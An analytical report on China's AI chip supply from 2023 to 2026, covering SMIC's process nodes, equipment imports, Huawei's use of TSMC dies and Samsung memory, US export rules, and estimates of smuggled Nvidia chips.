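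Two years later, the same firm was less positive about SMIC's 7-nanometre yields. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) describe them as poor, partly because large dies are hard to make. SMIC gave a fairly small share of its advanced capacity to AI chips because phone processors were better business. Huawei relied on AI dies from TSMC while SMIC struggled to get production going. SMIC's output of AI dies became substantial only in 2025, so the firm's 2023 forecast was roughly right about the date but too optimistic about the yields.

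### N+3 and the argument over its name

SMIC took more than two years to move to its next process, N+3. Huawei's flagship phone of spring 2024, the Pura 70 Ultra, had a new processor, the Kirin 9010, but it was made with the same 7-nanometre process, according to a teardown reported in Sohail's *Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra Teardown Reveals The Kirin 9010 Is Mass Produced*. N+3 was used in the Kirin 9030, the chip in the Mate 80 Pro Max, according to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025).

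Observers' guesses about N+3 had ranged from an improved N+2 to a 5-nanometre process. TechInsights concluded that it was a scaled version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology, clearly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Epoch AI calls N+3 a 7-nanometre node in one place and counts it among "5–7 nm" processes in another. In 2023 Patel and colleagues had labelled N+3 a 5-nanometre process and expected it to have more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. It fell short of that, at 113 million.

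Huawei's roadmap, which Epoch AI also cites, gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 phone chips. Part of the difference may come from which circuits are counted, since memory cells pack more tightly than most logic. The label matters less than the gap to TSMC's N3P process, which is twice as dense, at about 224 million.

Epoch AI expects N+4 to raise density by about 20 per cent, to 137 million transistors per square millimetre, and to reach Huawei's AI chips with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Phones will probably get it sooner. By late 2028 TSMC should be producing a 1.6-nanometre-class process, and Epoch AI expects its density to stay at roughly double SMIC's until 2030. On that forecast, SMIC keeps advancing despite the controls but does not narrow TSMC's lead. It would also still be printing with DUV, which would take a growing number of steps.

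SMIC can add factories faster than it can increase the transistor density of its chips. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that its capacity at 7 nanometres and below would be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this estimate conservative, and it excludes factories that Huawei is building for itself. TSMC started its 7-nanometre process on the same type of scanner that SMIC has, and ran more than 100,000 wafers a month on that process alone.

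The number of wafers is a poor guide to the number of working chips unless the yield is also known. If SMIC had used all 45,000 wafers a month for 665-square-millimetre dies, it would have made about 17 million good ones a year at a defect density of 0.14, 8 million at 0.26, and only 1.5 million at 0.5. SMIC does not publish its defect density, so estimates of how many AI chips it could make differ widely even when they are based on the same number of wafers.

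### The foreign machines behind it

SMIC made these chips with much the same equipment that TSMC and Intel used for their own 7-nanometre-class processes, and bought most of it legally. Shen (2023) reported that Chinese factories imported $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography machines in the first seven months of 2023, more than ASML had expected to sell them in the whole year. Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition machines, earned 48 per cent of its third-quarter revenue from China, according to SemiWiki.

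China's purchases of chipmaking equipment kept rising after the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect, reaching a record $49.5 billion in 2024, according to figures from the industry association SEMI cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The five biggest toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam and KLA in the United States, ASML, and Tokyo Electron in Japan) sold China $38 billion of machines and services that year. That was 66 per cent more than in 2022 and 39 per cent of their worldwide revenue, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Much of this equipment went to factories for ordinary chips and memory, so the totals overstate how much went to SMIC's advanced lines.

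It is hard to say by how much, because many machines serve both 28- and 7-nanometre production. In 2023 Patel and colleagues accused SMIC of buying tools "for 28nm" and moving them to its 7-nanometre lines, and suspected that some sellers knew. The October 2022 rule depended on what the exporter knew, so such a move was hard to prevent.

The restrictions on named companies had another weakness. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Lam may have replaced some sales to restricted Chinese companies with sales to newer firms that did similar work but were not yet listed. Toolmakers outside the United States faced looser rules and increased their revenue from restricted companies as American controls tightened.

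In December 2024 BIS tried to close several of these gaps. It added 24 kinds of chipmaking equipment and three kinds of software to its controls and put 140 organisations on the Entity List, including SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close links to Huawei. BIS also claimed control over foreign-made machines bound for certain listed factories if the machines contain chips made with American technology, as nearly all modern machines do.

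The exemption for Japan and the Netherlands relied on both countries imposing matching controls. Patel and colleagues found that such controls often come six months late or never, and that Chinese buyers meanwhile rush to order years' worth of equipment. BIS also left CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, off the list. CXMT had expected to be on it and had stockpiled tools throughout 2024.

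The NXT:1980i was the longest-lasting gap. The Dutch rule of September 2023 covered only the NXT:2000i and later models. A month later, BIS placed restrictions on selling the 1980i to advanced factories, but other Chinese buyers could still order it. The Netherlands began requiring a licence for it in September 2024, which allowed the Dutch to refuse a sale but did not oblige them to.

Few sales seem to have stopped. Tom's Hardware gives China's share of ASML's system sales as 41 per cent in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025. According to a Centre for Technology & Statecraft analysis described in WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), Chinese chipmakers had received about 343 immersion scanners by early 2026, including 270 NXT:1980is. The analysis puts deliveries of the 1980i at about 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion. Nobody can check these numbers against ASML's published accounts.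 If they are right, more than half of China's immersion scanners arrived after the Kirin 9000S showed what SMIC could do with them, and the Dutch government must have approved dozens of the sales.

SMIC needs only a fraction of those scanners to make advanced chips. If each scanner can process 1,980 wafers a month, SMIC would need about 40 to reach its expected 2027 capacity of 80,000 wafers a month. It would need about 76 if the newer nodes required 50% more steps and the machines were idle 20% of the time. SMIC is probably limited more by other equipment, yield or a shortage of experienced engineers than by the number of scanners. A ban on new sales would therefore take years to reduce China's output of advanced chips.

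### The fight over servicing

American advocates of tighter controls have turned their attention to the machines already in China. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, proposes a presumption of denial for lithography exports to all of China and limits on ASML's servicing of immersion scanners installed there. The MATCH Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, contains similar proposals. The version attached to the Senate's defence bill would ban sales of all immersion scanners to China and end their servicing, according to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous lithography engineer with 30 years in the trade.

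Scanners need constant adjustment and spare parts, but ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that Chinese factories would keep running without its servicing. He said someone else would take over the work at once under another brand, as had already happened with other toolmakers' equipment, according to 王 (2026), *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, on the Chinese news site Guancha. ASML has billions of dollars of sales at stake, but his prediction fits what Chinese factories are doing. Tom's Hardware describes them hiring outside engineers and rebuilding older ASML machines with grey-market parts. With some 270 scanners of one model in the country, they could also strip some to repair others.

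@lithos_graphein goes further and argues that ending service would help China. ASML's engineers now control access to the scanners' parts and to the data the machines generate. If they left, a Chinese toolmaker could take the scanners apart, study the data and learn how ASML improves its designs. It is uncertain how much a rival could learn this way, since copying a part's design is easier than making the part to the same precision.

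A scanner can also keep running after it has lost accuracy. A 28-nanometre line can tolerate alignment errors that would ruin a quadruple-patterned layer, so losing ASML's service would probably hurt SMIC's most advanced production first. This is the best argument for the servicing ban, though the effect could fade as Chinese engineers gained experience.

Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December 2026. Its supporters were trying to pass it as part of the annual defence act before the year-end recess, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The Dutch government called the bill an unacceptable extension of American law, and the EU's trade commissioner said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation. The bill would give the allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, during which Chinese factories would receive about 37 more NXT:1980is at the 2025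 rate of delivery.

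## 2023 to 2026: foreign dies and memory inside Huawei's AI chips

Huawei kept selling AI chips despite SMIC's trouble with large dies because it had a second source. TSMC had stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020, but in 2023 and 2024 it made more than 2.9 million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, according to Patel and colleagues. The customer on the order was Sophgo, a Chinese company.

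### The Sophgo orders

Sophgo designs chips for tasks such as video analysis. The head of Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines, is said to have co-founded Sophgo, according to heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. Sophgo was not on the Entity List, so TSMC could make chips for it if they stayed below the US performance limits.

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). TechInsights alerted TSMC, which told the American authorities. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that TSMC also suspended shipments to Sophgo because a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in the 910B.

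Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. heise wrote that a link would be surprising, since Bitmain depends on TSMC's factories and had a lot to lose. The House Select Committee on China calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei. The matching dies are strong evidence that Sophgo's order ended up with Huawei, but they don't show who arranged this.

TSMC might have noticed earlier. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that the design closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei itself.

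The official guidance was little help. In October 2023 BIS had told chip factories to be suspicious of any product that combined HBM with more than 50 billion transistors. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledges that chips with fewer transistors can exceed the performance limit. The Ascend die is probably one of them. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also makes at 7 nanometres, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, a 665-square-millimetre Ascend die would have about 44 billion. The 910B, which uses one of these dies, has a TPP of 376 × 16 = 6,016, well over the limit of 4,800.

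TSMC's customers could also have their dies packaged elsewhere, so a factory might never see the finished chip. BIS says some contracts may also have barred factories from studying the design files. A factory often had to rely on what its customer said a chip could do.

### What was inside the 910C

The Ascend 910C combines two of these dies. TechInsights opened several samples and found TSMC dies and an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Notebookcheck reports that TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production had since stopped.

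A few samples can't show where all the other 910Cs came from. McGuire notes that Huawei's 2026 chips have a lower TPP than the 910C, and suggests that TSMC may have made nearly all of the earlier dies. Epoch AI's explanation for the change is compatible with this. It says Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950 because it expected to depend more on SMIC, whose yields on large dies are poor.

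Patel and colleagues believe that, besides the AI dies, Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make a 5-nanometre server processor and the switches for its CloudMatrix system. If so, SMIC had more capacity left for AI dies.

### Thirteen million stacks of memory

Huawei needed HBM as well as dies. Until the end of 2024, Samsung could legally sell HBM to most Chinese companies, and it was keen to do so because it had won little business from Western designers of AI chips. Patel and colleagues say Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei.

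BIS moved to stop these sales on 2 December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule requires a licence for HBM with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack. Each stack in a 910C supplies about 400 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 3.6. The foreign direct product rule extended the limit to memory from South Korea.

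Suppliers had until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to China in the four weeks between the announcement and the deadline, out of 11.4 million that it sold there directly. Including other suppliers and indirect routes, China obtained 13 million. The press had reported the planned restrictions for months, so buyers were ready. Patel and colleagues also write that Samsung exported as much as it could throughout the quarter, so part of the rush may have come before the announcement.

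Each 910C uses eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks, so the 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, before any losses in packaging. The stacks supplied in the last four weeks alone were enough for 875,000. If BIS had enforced the rule from the day it announced it, Huawei would have had memory for about 750,000.

Some HBM still reached China in 2025. Patel and colleagues report that companies including CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied it attached to non-functional chips. They believe this trade has stopped but do not rule out others.

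### From dies to computing power

Suppose Huawei had put all 2.9 million TSMC dies into 910Cs, and that a fifth of the packages failed.

1. At two dies each, Huawei could assemble 1.45 million packages. They would need 11.6 million stacks of HBM, which the stockpile could just about cover.
2. Four fifths of the packages would work, which makes 1.16 million chips.
3. Each chip performs 2 × 376 = 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 76 per cent of an H100's 989 trillion.
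4. Together they would come to about 880,000 H100e.

That is four times the arithmetic capacity of all the H20s that China imported up to April 2025. The real advantage is smaller because, according to McGuire, researchers at DeepSeek found that a 910C performs only about 60 per cent as well as an H100. At that rate the chips would equal about 700,000 H100s. Even so, the diverted dies could give China much more training capacity than legal imports of H20s.

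### Why the counts of Huawei's output disagree

In June 2025 the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI both estimated about 800,000.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | What it covers | H100e on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 | AI chips that China "would make"; unclear whether this includes chips with TSMC dies | 76,000 if all were 910Bs, 152,000 if all were 910Cs |
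| Patel and colleagues | 2024 | 507,000 | Finished Ascends, mostly 910Bs, with dies from TSMC or SMIC | At least 193,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Finished Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs, with dies from TSMC or SMIC | 554,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Finished Ascends, whatever the origin of their parts | About 550,000 if the mix was the same |

McGuire attributes another estimate, 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, to SemiAnalysis. But SemiAnalysis's own report, by Patel and colleagues, gives nearly that range for 2026, assuming Huawei would have only Chinese memory by then.

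The count for 2024 also affects the comparison with Nvidia. If there were 200,000 Huawei chips, their combined computing power was about half that of Nvidia's legal deliveries to China, but if there were 507,000, it was greater.

Patel and colleagues say the figure of 200,000 is far off. It could still be compatible with their estimate if the Commerce Department counted only chips with dies from SMIC. The 805,000 chips of 2025 contain 1.46 million dies (653,000 × 2 + 152,000). To account for 200,000 910Cs, SMIC would have needed to supply 400,000 of those dies, a little over a quarter. The rest could have come from the TSMC stockpile. But no public evidence shows that the department counted this way.

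The example also shows how a stockpile can obscure SMIC's actual output. An observer who credited SMIC with all 1.46 million dies would overestimate its output more than threefold. Once the stockpile ran out, Huawei's production would fall from 805,000 chips a year to about 200,000 unless SMIC expanded, even though SMIC was making as many dies as before. Nor does the 59 per cent rise in Huawei's output from 2024 to 2025 show that SMIC expanded, because Huawei could have achieved it by using up TSMC dies faster.

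TSMC's dies could have been enough for all the AI chips Huawei made in the two years. If nearly all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the two years' output contained about 2 million dies. If a fifth of packages failed, Huawei would have needed 2.5 million, still fewer than TSMC delivered.

Patel and colleagues say SMIC made some of the dies, but their figures for its share are hard to reconcile. They say Huawei's output would have been much lower without TSMC's dies. They also expect SMIC to have made enough dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, which would have made the stockpile unnecessary. McGuire suggests SMIC made few or none. Because these estimates differ so much, the number of finished chips is weak evidence of how many dies SMIC could make alone.

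The memory figures are more consistent. If a 910B takes half as much HBM as a 910C, Huawei used about 10 million stacks in the two years, including those in failed packages. The 3 million left over would supply about 400,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates 430,000, which includes HBM smuggled in 2025. Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, which now looks a little early. But other Chinese chip designers may have used some of it.

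### The foundry rule and its gap

BIS responded to the Sophgo case in less than three months with its foundry due diligence rule of 16 January 2025. Companies had to comply from 31 January. The rule reversed the burden of proof, so a factory must now presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a restricted data-centre chip that needs a licence, wherever the customer is.

The factory can overcome the presumption if it has good grounds to trust the designer. BIS approved 33 designers at the outset, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Others count as "authorised" if they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, have no Chinese parent, and give the factory information about themselves and their chips, which the factory must report to BIS every quarter. This status was meant to be temporary, but in April 2026 BIS gave designers until the end of the year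 to apply for full approval.

For other designers, the factory or an approved packaging company could confirm that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The Ascend die, with an estimated 44 billion, would fail this test. BIS chose criteria that do not depend on the designer's honesty. A factory knows which process it is using, and a packaging company can help it verify the number of transistors.

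The rule had a serious legal weakness because it relied on a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. According to the House Select Committee on China, this left it unclear whether TSMC could again send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the new checks. In a letter published in July 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote that the loophole "remains open today" and cited reports that an unknown number of advanced chips might be reaching China through it (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). No one has publicly documented another leak of AI dies on the scale of Sophgo's, but Sophgo's orders went unnoticed until someone opened a chip.

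BIS tightened the rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that factories and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. The Korean trade newspaper ETNews reports that BIS sharply restricted the route through approved packaging companies to keep Chinese firms from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries (이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packaging companies may lose orders as a result.

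The tighter rule took effect 25 months after TSMC cut off Sophgo. Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei to use up its last TSMC dies by about June 2026, five months before the rule took effect.

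## 2023 to 2026: smuggled chips

A Chinese company that wanted Nvidia's chips could buy finished servers from a middleman, without needing to deceive a chip factory. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, who often put eight in a machine and sell the machines to distributors, cloud companies and data centres around the world. An export licence depends on where a server ends up, but each seller along the way deals mainly with the next buyer.

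In late 2023, analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought little smuggling was going on but expected more, according to Epoch AI. The October 2023 rule had just ended legal sales of the A800 and H800, and the April 2025 ban on the H20 later gave buyers another reason to turn to smugglers.

### From the server maker to the buyer

The best-documented route comes from an indictment that American prosecutors unsealed in March 2026. They charged three people, one of them a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives their account of the scheme, which remains an allegation:

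1. Two of the defendants worked for the server maker and knew brokers with customers in China. They directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers in that company's name.
2. The server maker assembled many of the machines in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to the Southeast Asian company.
3. The defendants and the company's executives prepared false records, so that the server maker's compliance staff would believe the company was going to use the servers itself.
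4. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers this way in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. They did not charge Supermicro itself, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*.

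To prepare for the server maker's August 2025 audit of the Southeast Asian company, the alleged smugglers filled a rented warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, which looked real but did not work. They reused some of the dummies for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras filmed one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies.

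Epoch AI's list also includes simpler and much smaller cases, such as a college student with six A100s and a Shenzhen merchant with 60. A broker calling himself William arranged a much larger order, worth $120 million, for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation, but Epoch AI still lists its 2,400 chips as diverted.

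Chinese law does not forbid trading in the chips, so sellers in China have little reason to hide the trade. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops offering the chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. Prices can be one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found Chinese companies still advertising restricted chips openly in November 2026. Some claimed to resell the chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong.

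### Counting what nobody declares

Epoch AI published the most thorough estimate of the total in April 2026. Epoch reasoned that every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so it estimated the flow at each end with a separate model. Both models are Monte Carlo simulations, which thousands of times draw each uncertain number at random from a plausible range and record the spread of the results.

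The diversion model starts with cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which together involve about 282,000 H100e. The researchers reduce this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China. They then divide the reduced figure by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has been discovered.

Nobody knows the detection rate, so the researchers chose a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion, about 25 per cent of which is detected, and corporate fraud, at 33 per cent. They expected a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often uncover earlier shipments. The report's main text gives the detection rate a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a note gives 10 to 60 per cent with almost the same median. The discrepancy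 hardly affects the central estimate, but it does affect the low end, because a given amount of known smuggling implies a total one third larger at a detection rate of 60 per cent than at 80 per cent.

The model counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers as diverted, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that seem to be missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. A rough calculation that takes the middle of each range and counts the other cases in full gives about 191,000 H100e. The researchers assume that about 80 per cent of what the sources report is accurate, which leaves 153,000. Dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000. The full simulation has a somewhat lower median of 530,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

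The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The assumed ranges for 2024 are 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, which gives about 118,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling instead of using sellers, so the researchers assume that sellers handle only about 82 per cent of the total, which raises the estimate to roughly 144,000 chips. In the simulation, a few very large sellers can push the total well above that.

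For 2025 the researchers widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers, because there was less reporting on how many there were. They also allowed for larger sellers during the H20 ban, from April to July. The Financial Times had reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips in those months, and that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million. The resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e for the two years, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

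Epoch AI combined the two models, giving more weight to diversion, and estimated that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is closer to the resale figure, even though diversion has more weight, because both distributions have long tails of very high values, and averaging draws from them raises the median.

At 660,000 H100e, smuggling would have supplied three times as much arithmetic capacity as all the H20s China imported legally up to April 2025. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing power, or more than half at the top of the interval. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

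### Two earlier estimates

Epoch AI compares its results with two earlier estimates. Grunewald and Fist estimated smuggling in 2024 for CNAS, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals.

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
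| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Over the two years, Epoch AI's count of chips is about 25% higher than the others', but its total in H100e is almost 50% higher. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells such as the B200, while ChinaTalk assumes that more were H100s. The Financial Times found that the B200 was both the most sought-after and the most widely available chip on the black market, which supports Epoch AI's assumption.

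The similar totals are weaker evidence than they seem because the estimates share inputs. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, including the number of sellers in 2024 and the usual range of sales per seller. If CNAS misjudged the market, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's diversion model is more independent, but it relies heavily on two cases.

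### How much depends on Megaspeed

The alleged Supermicro scheme accounts for about 141,000 H100e in the list of diversion cases, and Megaspeed for about 111,000. Together they make up 89 per cent of the total. The other ten cases add up to about 30,000.

The evidence in these two cases differs in quality. Prosecutors put the Supermicro allegations to a grand jury and say that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between two counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, might have been in China, in storage, or at a site that Nvidia had not counted. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

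Without Megaspeed, the known cases total 171,000 H100e instead of 282,000. The effect on the diversion model is smaller, because it already assumes that many of the missing chips never went to China. The rough calculation above falls by 29 per cent, from 610,000 to about 435,000. If the full simulation's median fell by the same proportion, it would be about 375,000, little more than half the resale estimate. The combined figure would fall by less than 29 per cent, because the resale model does not use Megaspeed.

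A sceptic could go further and count only the $510 million of Supermicro servers for which prosecutors give dates. At that case's average price of about $18,000 per H100e, those servers equal 29,000 H100e. Adding the ten smaller cases brings the total to 59,000, about a fifth of the full list. The list by itself therefore cannot rule out a much smaller trade. The case for a large trade depends on how much smuggling went undetected and on the busy market inside China.

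### The servers missing from Malaysia's exports

Customs records can be used to check estimates of smuggling without guessing a detection rate. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

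Smugglers would produce this kind of gap. They have reason to lie to Malaysian customs, which may stop a shipment, but much less reason to lie to Chinese customs. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since 2025. In June 2026 Malaysian officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) (the price in the title is in Singapore dollars). In October officers stopped another shipment, worth $12.2 million, whose papers listed the servers as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Together the two seizures amount to less than 1 per cent of the gap.

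The gap could have innocent causes too. If a company sends Malaysian-made servers to Hong Kong and a trader there resells them to the mainland, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also contain no restricted chips.

If the whole $3.2 billion did go on smuggled AI servers, though, it would have bought about 180,000 H100e at $18,000 each, or 90,000 to 120,000 if the declared values included a smuggler's markup. Some of these servers may belong to cases already on Epoch AI's list, so they can't simply be added to its total. They would make the lower part of its range more believable, since a single country could account for a third or more of the 290,000 at the bottom. They would be little help in judging whether the true figure is nearer to 660,000 or to 1.6 million.

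C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, also found cases of diversion in public records. It searched only six months of government documents and counted only chips that the records named, so it considers its total almost certainly too low.

### Seventeen months from inspection to blacklist

The Megaspeed case also shows how slowly the government can act on a suspicion. According to a timeline published jointly by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

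BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, and there are two accounts of the delay. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* relays reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, then held up the listing for months although the Treasury secretary wanted it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) says Commerce stopped because the Justice Department asked it to. Both may be true, since they could describe different stages. But BIS can list a company without proving a crime, so a criminal investigation does not obviously explain why it had to wait. BIS acted about two weeks after the press reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him.

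The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and sets a presumption of denial for any licence application. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, which says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

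In the 17 months between the inspection and the listing, the main barrier was Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed. That decision did not bind other suppliers, and Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed reportedly also bought from the server maker Aivres. BIS could have sent Nvidia and others an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has asked Commerce for a list of all such letters since January 2025.

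Whether Nvidia had a formal warning matters because a seller's liability depends on what it knew. When Jensen Huang testified to Scott's committee on 3 December 2026, he based his defence on what Nvidia knew. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export laws and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. He said the smuggling happened further down the supply chain, at "our customers' customers' customer".

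Huang also told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports his explanation that sales stopped because Nvidia's inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to open every box. He said servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them. If he is right about the storage times, some of the 50,000 missing chips may have been in boxes, but a company that was hiding diversion would also have kept the inspectors away from the boxes.

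Huang's admission added only limited information, since prosecutors had been bringing smuggling cases for some time and he gave the senators no numbers. But Nvidia will now find it harder to argue that it had no reason to look closely at a customer. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading investors with earlier statements that Nvidia had seen no evidence of diversion. He denied misleading them.

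### Twenty-five officials abroad

BIS has few people to catch smugglers. Its head, Kessler, told Congress in July that the enforcement unit had 299 positions and 25 officials overseas, and that its resources were "spread too thin" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The unit enforces all American controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, including those against Russia. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* counted one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

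The overseas staff has grown. In June 2025 BIS had 12 officers abroad and wanted 30, according to Axios (2025). It now wants 65, along with 669 enforcement positions and an increase in its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Money may not be enough. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that nearly a fifth of the bureau's staff have left and that it processes about a quarter fewer licences. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last drawn one up in 2016.

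If Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were installed eight to a server, an inspector would have 17,000 servers to check. At one minute per serial number, that would take about seven working weeks, and the serial numbers would prove little if someone had moved the labels to dummy servers.

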